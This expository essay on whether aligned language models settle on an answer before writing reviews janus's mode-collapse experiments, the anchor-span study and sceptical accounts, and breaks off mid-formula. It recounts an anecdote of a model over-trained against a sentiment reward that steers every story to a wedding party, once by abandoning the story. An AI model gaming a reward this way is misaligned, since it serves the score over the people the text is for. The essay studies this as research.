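# Whether an aligned language model has chosen its answer before it writes

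## How a language model writes and what it would mean to have chosen already

A large language model writes by adding one small piece of text at a time to the text it already has. Developers give assistant models further training, called alignment, so that they answer helpfully and avoid harm. When someone changes the text that an aligned model is continuing, the model often still reaches the same ending. Some readers take this as a sign of an agent that has chosen an answer and steers towards it. Others think the model is still drawing each piece from a probability distribution that training has narrowed.

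*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 essay written by someone then at the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a case that shows what they disagree about. An OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 was asked whether bugs are real, and its answer ended by leaving the matter "up to the individual to decide". The second sentence of the answer was then replaced with an odd claim about shadows and substance. When the model continued from there, it produced the same closing sentence word for word. The essay calls such an ending an attractor, meaning that continuations reach it from many starting texts, including altered ones. Whether the model had "already chosen" that ending depends on how it produces text and on what choosing means.

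### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Models split some languages into smaller pieces than others. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A separate and much simpler step draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text. A system that writes this way is called an autoregressive sampler.

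The probability of a whole answer follows from the product rule. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer y, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

where the bar means "given". Small differences at each step become very large over a sentence. Twenty tokens that each have probability 0.99 come out together about 82 per cent of the time. If each has probability 0.6, that exact sentence appears roughly once in 27,000 attempts, even though every token in it may have been the likeliest one available.

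A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens might follow the words "Bugs are" with *real* at a probability of 0.6, *everywhere* at 0.3 and *imaginary* at 0.1. The person running the model can sharpen or flatten these probabilities with a setting called temperature, which divides the model's scores before it turns them into probabilities. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescaling the results to add up to one. At temperature 0.5, the three probabilities are squared, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

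Entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over all tokens, measures how spread out the distribution is. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of choices, which is 3 if the probability is split equally among three tokens and 1 if one token is certain.

| Temperature | *real* | *everywhere* | *imaginary* | Entropy (natural log) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 2.8 |
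| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Temperature 0 conventionally means greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding involves no chance, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that the same model with the same context will always produce the same string. The essay's author ran text-davinci-002 at temperature 0, so getting the same output from an unchanged prompt would have been uninformative. But the edit changed the context, and determinism alone does not require two different contexts to lead to the same last sentence.

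### From base model to aligned model

Training starts with a huge collection of existing text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. The true token is then added to the context for the next prediction, even if the model had given another token a higher probability. This practice is called teacher forcing. This stage produces a base model, which continues text of any kind and has no special tendency to answer as an assistant.

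Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, still by next-token prediction. The contractors also ranked batches of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The language model then wrote answers of its own, the reward model scored each complete answer, and reinforcement learning shifted the language model's probabilities towards answers that scored well. This last part is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. (text-davinci-002 learned from the same human feedback data, but by a method that the essay's later correction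 says was not RLHF.)

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a language model trained hard to maximise its score can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty to the training, which grows as the tuned model's distribution moves away from the original model's. Choosing a token incurs a penalty if the tuned model gives it a probability of 0.9 and the original gave it 0.3, but not if both give it 0.3. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already used such a penalty, and *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) compares it to an elastic band. The penalty is common but not universal. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a training run on mathematics problems without one.

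Developers now often add another stage of reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check. People have come to describe language models in the terms of that field. Researchers treat each token as an action and the text so far as the situation in which the model acts (*DéjàQ*, 2026). A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is called a policy, so a language model is a policy. The term does not imply purpose, since choosing between actions by flipping a fair coin is also a policy.

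Alignment changes the distribution a great deal. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of next-token choices in base models and their aligned versions, and found that alignment typically cut it by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the reduction could be as large as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when outputs concentrate on a few completions although many would be acceptable.

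### What "it only predicts the next token" can mean

People who doubt that a model could have chosen its ending in advance often say that it only predicts the next token. That phrase can be a claim about how the model was trained, what it outputs, or what happens inside it.

The claim that language models are trained only to predict the next token is true of base models but incomplete for aligned ones. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that later training changes what the system is for. They compare it to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. A sceptic can accept this argument about function without conceding that the model plans any particular answer. Pretraining and RLHF also differ mechanically. Under teacher forcing in pretraining, the model's guess never enters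 the text, so it cannot make later tokens easier to predict, and the loss does not reward steering. In RLHF, the model's own tokens make up the answer that is scored, so an early token that leads to a well-scored ending is reinforced along with it.

Even the pretraining objective has effects well beyond one token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers a proof that minimising next-token loss yields models whose output computationally limited tests cannot distinguish from the training text. But in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a simple task on which teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier steps during training, fails. The model receives a list of links forming several paths out of a central point, and must write the route to a goal at the end of one path. Only the first step requires looking ahead.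 Each later point has a single onward link, so the model can learn to copy the next link from the list without ever learning which path to take. Both architectures they tried, the Transformer and Mamba, failed even on fresh examples of the kind they had trained on. The objective can therefore prevent a model from learning to look ahead in at least some tasks, and whether a given model has learned to do so has to be tested.

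"Next-token predictor" is plainly correct as a claim about a language model's output. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as an opponent, calls it "an engineering fact". But it rules out very little, because, as Bachmann and Nagarajan note, the product rule allows any distribution over sequences to be written as a series of next-token distributions, including the distribution of letters written by someone who had decided on every word beforehand.

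Neither the objective nor the output format implies the remaining claim, that the model computes its probabilities only by consulting patterns of which token tends to follow which. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks. A line break is itself a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line using curved shapes in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to compare one quantity with another. This is good evidence that Claude does more than look up word frequencies, but it is no evidence that Claude picks a closing sentence in advance, since counting characters does not require knowing how the text will end.

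### Three senses of a settled answer

"Already chosen" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the answer is predictable, that the model encodes it, or that the model pursues it, and any one of these can be true without the other two.

An answer is **predictable** if it is nearly certain before sampling starts, even if the wording that leads to it varies freely. The probability of an ending is the sum, over all possible openings, of the opening's probability times the probability of the ending after that opening. Suppose the three openings above lead to "it is up to the individual" with probabilities 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. The ending's probability is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.93, even though the first token was uncertain. An experimenter who forced the least likely opening would still see the ending nine times in ten. The calculation does not involve a goal. The measure only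 makes sense at a temperature above 0, because greedy decoding makes every answer certain, including ones the model was close to not giving.

A model's writing can also become more predictable when it has no answer to plan for. Yang and colleagues found that the effective number of choices tends to shrink as a model writes, even when the prompt is a string of random characters.

An answer is **encoded** if an internal state represents it early and helps to cause it. Researchers can test whether the state represents the answer with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from the model's internal activations. To test whether the state helps to cause the answer, they need an intervention such as steering, which adds a chosen vector to those activations to see whether the output changes. A probe alone is not enough, because information can be present in a network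 without affecting the output. An encoded answer need not have been predictable from the prompt. For example, a model might be equally likely to begin a story on a happy or a sad note, and its activations after the first line might represent the corresponding ending and help to cause it. That ending is encoded, although nobody could have predicted it before the first line. The model also might not keep to the encoded ending if someone rewrites the third line to take the story in a new direction.

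An answer is **pursued** if the system tries another way to reach it when something disturbs the first. A chess program that calculates afresh from each position can do this without the other two. It answers an unexpected move with a different line of attack, still aimed at mate, but it is far from certain to beat a strong opponent and need not hold any particular final position in memory. A language model would be doing the same if it wrote a new argument for the same conclusion after an editor had removed the old one. Returning to the conclusion is not enough, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom.

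Different experiments on language models test each of these possibilities. Sampling many answers to the same prompt tests whether the answer is predictable. Probes combined with interventions on the activations test whether it is encoded. A nudge, which is a change the experimenter makes to the prompt or to the text so far, comes closest to testing whether the answer is pursued, if the experiment can distinguish a model that changes its route to reach the answer from one that has a strong habit of giving it. The edit to the answer about bugs was a nudge, made without a probe or an intervention on the activations.

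## The 2022 observation and the case for an agent with a settled answer

The edited answer about bugs comes from a series of informal tests in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which an author writing as janus published on 8 November 2022. The tests compared two models that OpenAI then offered to developers, the base model GPT-3 (davinci) and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When janus asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, davinci's answers varied widely. Those of text-davinci-002 were nearly all alike, and the probability it gave to each token was often above 99 per cent. It answered "Are AIs real?" with almost the same template. janus remarked that the model was definite only in saying that there is no definite answer.

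### Editing the answer about bugs

The editing test started from text-davinci-002's response, at temperature 0, to a variation of the question. The response began with a statement that there is no one answer and ended by leaving the matter to the individual.

janus first changed a single word. The opening sentence began "There is no one answer to this question since there", and janus replaced the last "there" with "bugs" and let the model continue from that point. The new word forced a different end to the sentence, and the model supplied one that fitted. The answer then closed with the old thought in a new order: "whether or not bugs are real is up to each individual to decide".

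After the next edit, the one about shadows and substance, the model wrote the same closing sentence again, word for word. The larger edit therefore changed the ending less.

janus went on to try several more changes, and one of them finally broke the pattern. The answer no longer left the matter to the individual and even concluded that bugs are probably real. The probabilities of its tokens stayed high all the same. The edit had moved the model from one confident answer to another, without passing through a state in which many answers were likely.

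janus concluded from these trials that most small edits did not take the answer off its template. When an edit did change the course of the text, the continuation stayed consistent with it "for as long as it takes to still make sense" and then returned to the template. This suggests steering, because the sentences before the return took account of the edit, and a program that pasted in a stock closing line would not need them to. It is harder to say what such a return can prove about goals.

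janus also reported finding no such attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures. The comparison matters because a low temperature makes any model repetitive, and if davinci had shown the same behaviour there would be nothing to explain about alignment. But janus did not record how many prompts or edits went into the search.

### Random numbers, a story that kept ending, and temperature

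At first janus suspected that the instruction data contained many diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and that asking whether something is real might look enough like a controversial question to trigger the same response. Two other tests made this explanation seem too narrow.

In one experiment, janus asked the base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002 for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much stronger preference for 97. People are poor at choosing random numbers, so the bias could have come from imitating a person. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. Slightly rewording the request for an integer usually left the model's top choice unchanged, but an entirely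 different prompt often changed it, usually to 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70 per cent for the new favourite. The bias largely disappeared when the prompt imitated a Python session, where text-davinci-002 spread its numbers more evenly than davinci did.

A model's favourite number is a clear case of a predictable answer, but it offers little evidence that the model pursues that answer, because a one-token answer has no intermediate steps in which to observe the pursuit.

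The other test used a greentext, a kind of story from the forum 4chan in which an anonymous narrator reports events in short lines. LaMDA, a Google language model, had hired the narrator as its lawyer through the engineer Blake Lemoine. Nearly every continuation soon ended with the narrator leaving. When janus restarted the story from a slightly later point, it ended in essentially the same way, though the Google employee was now usually "disappointed" or "relieved". OpenAI's training examples are unlikely to have included many greentexts about legal representation for software. janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text where nobody had trained the model to be narrow.

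Several people suggested to janus that alignment might simply act like a lower temperature. If text-davinci-002 behaved like a base model at temperature 0.5, for example, running it at temperature 2 would exactly undo the change and restore the base model's variety. janus tried 1.4, which made little difference, and 1.9, which soon produced nonsense. Until the first nonsensical token, the samples at 1.9 still stayed close to the answer that there is no universal answer.

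For example, suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.99, nine sensible alternatives a combined 0.0099, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 0.0001.

| Temperature | Favourite token | Nine sensible alternatives | 50,000 nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

Raising the temperature makes sensible alternatives slightly more likely but adds far more nonsense, because there are so many more nonsensical continuations, so no setting produces text that is both varied and readable. If alignment had only sharpened the base model's distribution, some setting between 1 and 1.9 would have restored it, and 1.4 should already have brought back much of the variety. On this prompt, then, the change was more than a uniform drop in temperature, though some readers replied that scaling up the model's scores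 across the board would still explain much of what janus saw.

These tests led janus to question what kind of system text-davinci-002 was. In janus's description, a base model is a simulator, and each sample unrolls a different world consistent with the prompt. On the prompts that collapsed, text-davinci-002 put almost all its probability on one outcome, even though many other continuations were consistent and harmless. Its behaviour there, janus wrote, "resembles that of a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but janus added, "I do not yet know the significance of this observation."

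### Weaknesses in the evidence

The cases are few, and janus chose them because they were striking. The same model gave varied answers to other prompts. Collapse was most likely with questions and instructions, the formats closest to the training data. janus could sometimes prevent it by including varied examples in the prompt. The essay does not estimate how often collapse occurs.

Even the central example was less extreme than it looked. A commenter asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" and checked the probabilities for the first token of the answer. "Yes" had about 38 per cent, and "There", which usually led to a sentence about there being no simple answer, had about 36 per cent. Another 12 per cent went to a token that always led to "Bugs are real." At temperature 0 the model therefore answered that bugs are real. When the commenter asked for a clear and concise answer, straightforward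 replies rose above 95 per cent. Another reader repeated the measurement and said the essay would have led them to guess 90 per cent for the evasive opening.

Both of the edits described in detail kept the opening words "There is no one answer to this question." An answer that opens like that has few natural endings, and leaving the matter to the individual is one of them. The editing test therefore shows that the ending was stable once the evasive opening was in place, but not that the model was bound to evade the question from the start.

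The greentext has a similar problem. One commenter got reasonable endings from text-davinci-002 at temperature 1 by asking for a long story, and a fanciful ending at temperature 0.2 by asking for a fanciful ending. Another pointed out that the story's early exits followed from an earlier line in which a character says he was joking, which leaves little for a lawyer to do.

The most serious problem is that janus misidentified the training method. The essay's original title ended in "due to RLHF", which janus had to correct within weeks. OpenAI's documentation later showed that text-davinci-002 came from supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token prediction on chosen examples. The examples were answers written by people and model outputs that human raters had scored seven out of seven. janus had inferred RLHF partly from the model's behaviour, because the attractors looked like the product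 of training that rewards outcomes, and in this case the inference was wrong.

Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly to text-davinci-002's collapse. An OpenAI researcher said that the top-rated outputs used to train it came from a mix of previously trained models, and that few, if any, came from base models. If some of those models had gone through reinforcement learning, text-davinci-002 could have learned the collapse from their outputs. But text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with reinforcement learning, responded to the random-number prompt with a distribution much closer to davinci's even spread than to text-davinci-002's spike at 97. Although this result covers only one prompt, it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces more collapse than supervised fine-tuning.

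### The wedding parties

The example that looks most like pursuit of a goal is also the least well documented. janus heard about it from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and introduces it as "something like this". While Christiano was there, the team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The model's stories then ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

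Usually the story reached the party by a reasonable path, but in at least one case the model broke off the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding party. janus thought this might be a case of a model giving itself more options, since the sentence after a section break doesn't have to follow from anything before it.

If the anecdote is accurate, the ending was the same everywhere, the path to it changed with the starting point, and the model left the original story when it had no smooth path to that ending. This is close to the sense of "pursued" in which a system finds another way when the first is blocked. janus predicted that section breaks would become more common when a prompt offered no short, plausible transition to a wedding, which would have tested this reading. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate the behaviour further. The team had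 used only prompts from a collection of fiction, and no transcripts accompany the anecdote.

Another explanation for the weddings is that a simple sentiment scorer probably gives them a higher positive score than most other happy events, which makes a wedding the highest-scoring content for nearly any story. This explains the choice of ending but not how the model reached it.

### Output as an act

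What developers want an assistant to do gives a better argument for an agent than the resemblance described so far. Suppose someone asks whether a claim is true and the model's information makes it 80 per cent likely. A forecaster of text would answer "Yes" in 80 per cent of samples and "No" in the rest, whereas a good assistant would answer "Probably" every time. One commenter on the bugs example defended OpenAI's training on these grounds, arguing that low variety is often intended because the output is supposed to be the best reply, which does not need to vary.

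On this view, an aligned model's token probabilities describe what the model will do and no longer estimate what some writer would put next. The two kinds of training produce this difference for a mathematical reason.

In next-token prediction, suppose that the word after a certain passage is "yes" in 80 per cent of documents and "no" in the others. If a model gives "yes" a probability p, its average loss is

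−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.8, where it equals 0.50. Raising p to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.93, because the rare "no" becomes very expensive. A rule that makes the honest probability the best one to report is called a proper scoring rule. It rewards calibration, meaning that things the model rates at 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time.

Reinforcement learning uses a different sum. If answer i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, the average reward is

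p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + …

and this is greatest when all the probability sits on the answer with the highest reward. If "Probably" scores 0.90 and "Most likely" scores 0.89, the best policy never writes "Most likely". A one-point advantage in the reward turns into certainty in the output. The KL penalty keeps real training short of that extreme, but the reward itself pushes towards it at every step.

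Random numbers fit this account. A reward model normally scores each answer on its own. If raters like every number equally, a model that always writes 97 gets the same reward as one that varies its choice, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety. The same holds for jokes. When researchers had ChatGPT generate 1,008 of them, more than 90 per cent were the same 25 jokes.

*Take 13 RLHF bad conditioning good*, an AI Alignment Forum post whose author admits the title is hyperbolic, goes further and describes RLHF as "sorta training the AI to be an agent" that moves through the space of possible texts. The model learns to prefer some directions a text can take, and it chooses words that steer the text that way. The post contrasts this with conditioning, in which developers put a human rating at the front of each training text, continue ordinary next-token prediction, and then ask for a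 good answer by putting a high rating in the prompt. Conditioning should produce a model that reproduces the whole range of highly rated answers, whereas RLHF encourages the model to remove any variation that could affect its reward, at least while the KL penalty is small.

In the discussion of the post, its author added that a model's output numbers make much more sense as probabilities when a proper scoring rule has shaped them. A critic objected that the network outputs a probability distribution either way. Both are right. The sampler draws from those numbers, so they are the true probabilities of what the model will write, but once a scoring rule no longer rewards calibration, there is no reason to expect them to match how often the same words come next in text written by people.

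The critic's stronger objection was text-davinci-002 itself. Its training on top-rated outputs was the nearest public example of what the post recommends, yet it had collapsed so thoroughly that readers blamed RLHF. The training used a proper scoring rule throughout, but that rule only makes a model match its training examples, and those examples were already narrow if raters gave top marks to one kind of answer. The argument about rewards can then apply indirectly, to the raters' selection of examples. However, it no longer singles out reinforcement learning as what creates agents, and the critic thought it clearer to speak of policies and the methods that optimise them.

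### One reward and one writer

Another line of thought concerns whose text the model is producing. A base model has learned from millions of writers, and a prompt rarely makes clear which sort of writer is at work. One can picture its distribution as a mixture,

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · p(y | x, a)

where a stands for a possible writer, p(a | x) is the weight that the prompt x gives to that writer, and the last factor is the probability that this writer would continue with y. Each writer has aims of their own, so sampling from a base model resembles picking a writer at random and then letting that writer finish.

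Two commenters on janus's tests described alignment as training that rewards one sort of writer in every context, because raters score every answer on a single scale of goodness. In their account, the weight on that writer grows until there is hardly any doubt about who is writing. One of them concluded that the result is an agent and that the useful question is which one. The commenter's answer was an obedient clerk with a habit of equivocating.

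The picture explains how a model could return to its original course after an edit. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a base model is evenly split between an assistant and a mystic, and the sentence about shadows is 100 times likelier to come from the mystic. After reading that sentence, the model should give the assistant a weight of about 1 per cent and continue mostly as the mystic would. Now suppose alignment has raised the odds in favour of the assistant to 10,000 to 1. The same sentence cuts those odds to 100 to 1, leaving the assistant at about 99 per cent. The model then treats the sentence as a strange thing for the assistant to have written and continues as the assistant would.

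The commenter who wrote about the clerk also used the picture to explain the Python exception. Being certain about the writer does not remove uncertainty about events, since a program that prints random numbers produces the same distribution whoever runs it. This explanation works for Python, but it should work equally well for a fair die, and text-davinci-002 predicted rolls as if the die were loaded.

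A single writer also doesn't have to be an agent with a goal for each answer. A clerk who ends every letter with the same sentence, for example, is following a fixed habit. Some readers accepted that the probability was concentrated, but described this as a change in the model's assumptions about the world behind the text it continues, not as a new kind of system.

### Anchor spans

The first systematic support for the agent view came two years after janus's tests. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models with versions trained with RLHF, mainly Meta's Llama 2 and its chat version. They sampled 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts, without editing the text.

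An aligned model's answers are less varied overall, so some overlap between them is expected. To allow for this, the team adjusted the sampling so that the aligned and base models had roughly equal variety in their short phrases. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total. They set this total to 0.9 for the aligned models and 0.7 for the base models. At 70 billion parameters, 44 per cent of four-token sequences were unique for the aligned model and 49 per cent for the base model. At 7 billion parameters, the figures were 45 per cent for the aligned model and 40 per cent for the base.

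Li and colleagues got a different result for long phrases. For each prompt they found the most common run of ten tokens, and in the aligned model it appeared in 60 of the 100 answers on average. That was almost twice the figure for the base model, so the base model also repeated itself a good deal under the tighter sampling. About a quarter of the aligned answers shared a run of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence.

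The team then lined up the 100 answers to each prompt with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. This showed whether the shared phrases came in the same order even when the text between them differed in length. The aligned model's answers overlapped throughout, most of all near the beginning and the end. Li and colleagues use the term "anchor spans" for stretches of at least 30 characters that occur at the same position in the lined-up text in at least 20 per cent of the answers. Nearly all the aligned model's answers to a question about Python and JavaScript contained several long anchor spans in the same order. For a question about gene editing, the base model's answers had none.

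The overlap at the end matters most for the question of a settled answer. The answers diverged in the middle and then converged again without anyone editing them. In that respect, the finding extends janus's to 80 prompts and to models that had certainly gone through RLHF. But the test is less demanding, because the answers diverged only through the model's own sampling, and none contained an inserted sentence that the model would hardly ever write. The comparison with base models also cannot show whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning created the anchors, since aligned models generally go through both.

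Li and colleagues also tested whether an aligned model's probabilities still work as forecasts. The model's confidence depended on whether it had written the preceding words. Its most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9 on text it had written itself, while the base model's average was well below 0.7 on both its own text and human-written text. On human-written text, the aligned model spread its probability over slightly more tokens than the base model did.

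The aligned models were also worse than their base models at predicting text, with higher perplexity across nine collections of documents. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so a higher value means worse prediction. The aligned models did worse even on chat data of the kind used in alignment, and further training on the same collections did not close the gap. In a test on the last words of stories, the smaller aligned model needed an average of 10.0 guesses to reach the right word, compared with 7.6 for its base model. Overconfidence alone would not explain this difference, because it can raise perplexity without changing the order of the candidates. The argument about output as an act would lead us to expect these results, though a model can also lose accuracy by forgetting some of its earlier training.

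Li and colleagues argue that the loss comes with the ability to act. Their starting point is the Bellman equation, the standard formula in reinforcement learning for the value V of a situation s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here a now stands for an action and R for its immediate reward. P gives the probability of each next situation s′, and γ, a number below one, reduces the weight of later rewards. If P is the same whatever the agent does, planning is pointless. The more control an agent has over what comes next, the more it can gain by planning.

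When a language model writes an answer, each new situation is the old text plus one token, and the uncertainty comes from the model's own later draws. A writer who announces three reasons needs to be fairly sure of going on to give three. If every token carries a 1 per cent risk of an error that ruins the answer, a 300-token answer has only about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one. According to Li and colleagues, training therefore favours passages from which the model can reliably predict its own continuation, such as anchor spans. A model of the world should keep all the uncertainty that real documents have, while an agent has to remove much of it from its own future. Li and colleagues suspect that no single model of fixed size can do both fully.

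The argument gives a reason why a system that plans long answers would have to be predictable to itself. But predictability does not show planning, since a recorded announcement is perfectly predictable and plans nothing. Evidence of planning would have to come from inside the model. In one attempt to find it, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on activations from the 28th of 32 layers in the smaller Llama 2 models, to predict tokens up to three places beyond the one the model was about to write. The probe was more accurate for the aligned model than for the base model.

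The authors give an obvious alternative explanation for that result, which is that the aligned model writes more predictable text. A probe can predict the end of a stock phrase from its beginning, whether or not the model has prepared the end. A cross-check in the same experiment supports this explanation. Probes on the base model's activations predicted the aligned model's coming tokens better than probes on the aligned model's activations predicted the base model's. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the text, and a network that was never aligned could detect it. Three tokens is also a very short distance when the claim concerns an ending several sentences away.

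## The case for a next-token sampler with a narrowed distribution

A model can return to the same ending without having chosen it in advance if that ending stays likely from each point the text reaches. Sceptics explain janus's tests this way. They accept that alignment concentrates probability on a few answers, but they don't think this makes an aligned model a different kind of system from a base model. They disagree among themselves about what alignment changed.

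### Sticking to the likeliest answer

Paul Christiano, the source of the wedding anecdote, gave the simplest account. He thought fine-tuning largely teaches a model to give its temperature-0 answer wherever it can, because the most likely answer is usually also the most reasonable one. Multiplying all the model's scores by a constant would have much the same effect. The effect would carry over to text unlike the fine-tuning data, such as the greentext about LaMDA, because the multiplier applies to every prompt. Christiano granted that the real change must be a little more complicated, since aligned models avoid some of the faults that base models show at temperature 0.

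Sharpening alone can make an edit look as if it had no effect. In an invented example, a base model about to write its last sentence gives an evasive ending a probability of 50 per cent and two other endings 25 per cent each. An edit earlier in the answer changes these figures to 40, 30 and 30. If the choice between endings is sharpened by raising each probability to the tenth power and rescaling, the evasive ending rises to 99.8 per cent without the edit and 90 per cent with it. The edit makes the other endings more likely in both models, but the evasive ending still appears in nine out of ten samples from the sharpened one. janus ran the edits at temperature 0, where even a large shift in probability is invisible unless it changes which token ranks first.

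janus had two replies. One was the failed attempt to restore variety by raising the temperature. The other was that the order of the model's preferences had changed. Multiplying scores by a constant never changes their order, so a model altered only in this way would write exactly what its base model writes at temperature 0. Yet text-davinci-002's favourite numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's. This comparison has a flaw, because text-davinci-002 came from a later base model, code-davinci-002. But janus had looked at that model too, and its number predictions were usually close to davinci's and just as unrelated to text-davinci-002's. Uniform scaling therefore can't be the whole explanation, although it could still be most of it on prompts where the base model's first choice was already sensible.

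janus also considered removing the extremely likely tokens and rescaling the rest. That fails as a general repair because some tokens ought to be nearly certain, such as the second half of a word that the model has already begun. Undoing the change would require knowing which certainties were justified.

A variant of Christiano's account, raised in a discussion of ChatGPT's rhymes, allows for planning ahead. In this variant, a base model may already identify a few coherent directions for the text but raise the probability of their first words only slightly, because real documents usually go somewhere else. Fine-tuning could make that boost much larger, since the directions the model identified tend to be rated highly. The aligned model would then plan no more than the base model, but the planning would affect its output far more. Another participant replied that this would be hard to distinguish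 from an increase in planning by looking at output probabilities. If the variant is right, a narrowed sampler could also encode its endings in advance, and so could its base model.

### A world where such answers are normal

Another reader of janus's tests suggested, in a comment later expanded into a post, that fine-tuning had changed the model's picture of the world. Fine-tuning texts are more polite and neutral than ordinary writing, so a model trained on them predicts text from a world where that tone is common and people equivocate about whether bugs are real. On this view, the greentext narrator keeps leaving because hostile exchanges are rare in that world, and leaving is a more plausible way to avoid one than suddenly becoming calm.

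The reader tested the idea by inserting "you are a murderer" into the middle of a prompt for a wedding toast. The continuation became wholesome again, because wedding toasts nearly always are, and one bizarre line doesn't change what is most likely to follow. The reader argued that GPT models had always done this, and that fine-tuning strengthens the tendency because it narrows the range of worlds as well as shifting it. The toast was a single informal trial, but it shows how a model can return to its earlier course in a case where nobody would suspect it of having a goal.

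The earlier calculation about the assistant and the mystic also applies here, with worlds in place of writers. One strange sentence left the assistant with a probability of 99 per cent. If each sentence counts as separate evidence, a second, equally strange one would make the odds even, and a third would reduce the probability of the assistant's world to 1 per cent. The account predicts that a model will stop returning once the inserted text is long enough or strange enough. This fits janus's finding that several varied examples in the prompt could prevent collapse.

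This account is consistent with the temperature result, because flattening the probabilities would not bring the old world back. Random numbers are harder to explain, because it is difficult to picture a world in which polite writing is common and fair dice favour their highest number. The reader called the reasoning on this point shaky, and also worried that the account might explain too much, because one can imagine a suitable world for almost any output. The reader tentatively expected reinforcement learning to change little for a long time, but thought that enough of it could turn a model into an optimiser of later outcomes.

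### A narrower range of goals

One of the commenters who pictured a base model as a mixture of writers said that the model in effect draws a conversational goal first and then words that serve it, and that scoring by raters shrinks the range of goals.

On this account, the text serves a goal, but the model need not have settled on an answer before writing. A model that nearly always samples the goal of avoiding offence will write evasive endings from many starting points without having fixed any ending beforehand. The account also predicts that the model would collapse less if raters judged separately whether answers were interesting, helpful or accurate, and training imitated the whole spread of their judgements instead of maximising one score.

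Another commenter objected that no conversational goal seems to make 97 the best random number, and thought Christiano's account explained the choice better. That account explains why a model would settle on one number, but scaling alone would have led it to the base model's most likely number.

### The model that did not favour 97

All three accounts apply to supervised fine-tuning as easily as to reinforcement learning, whereas the argument for an agent relies on rewards. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), a post from Conjecture, where janus had worked, compared the two kinds of training by testing text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 against the base model code-davinci-002. Again, text-davinci-003, the one trained with reinforcement learning, did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, two of them from janus's essay, the base model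 did not consistently have the highest entropy.

The post also reports a test of part of the greentext on davinci at temperature 0.3. The narrator left in six of the first ten continuations, and three others repeated endlessly. A base model can therefore produce the early exit too, at least at a low temperature, which weakens the greentext as evidence about alignment.

To explain the numbers, the post points to the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which supervised fine-tuning usually lacks. The penalty is easy to calculate if the original model spreads its probability evenly over n numbers:

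KL = log n − H

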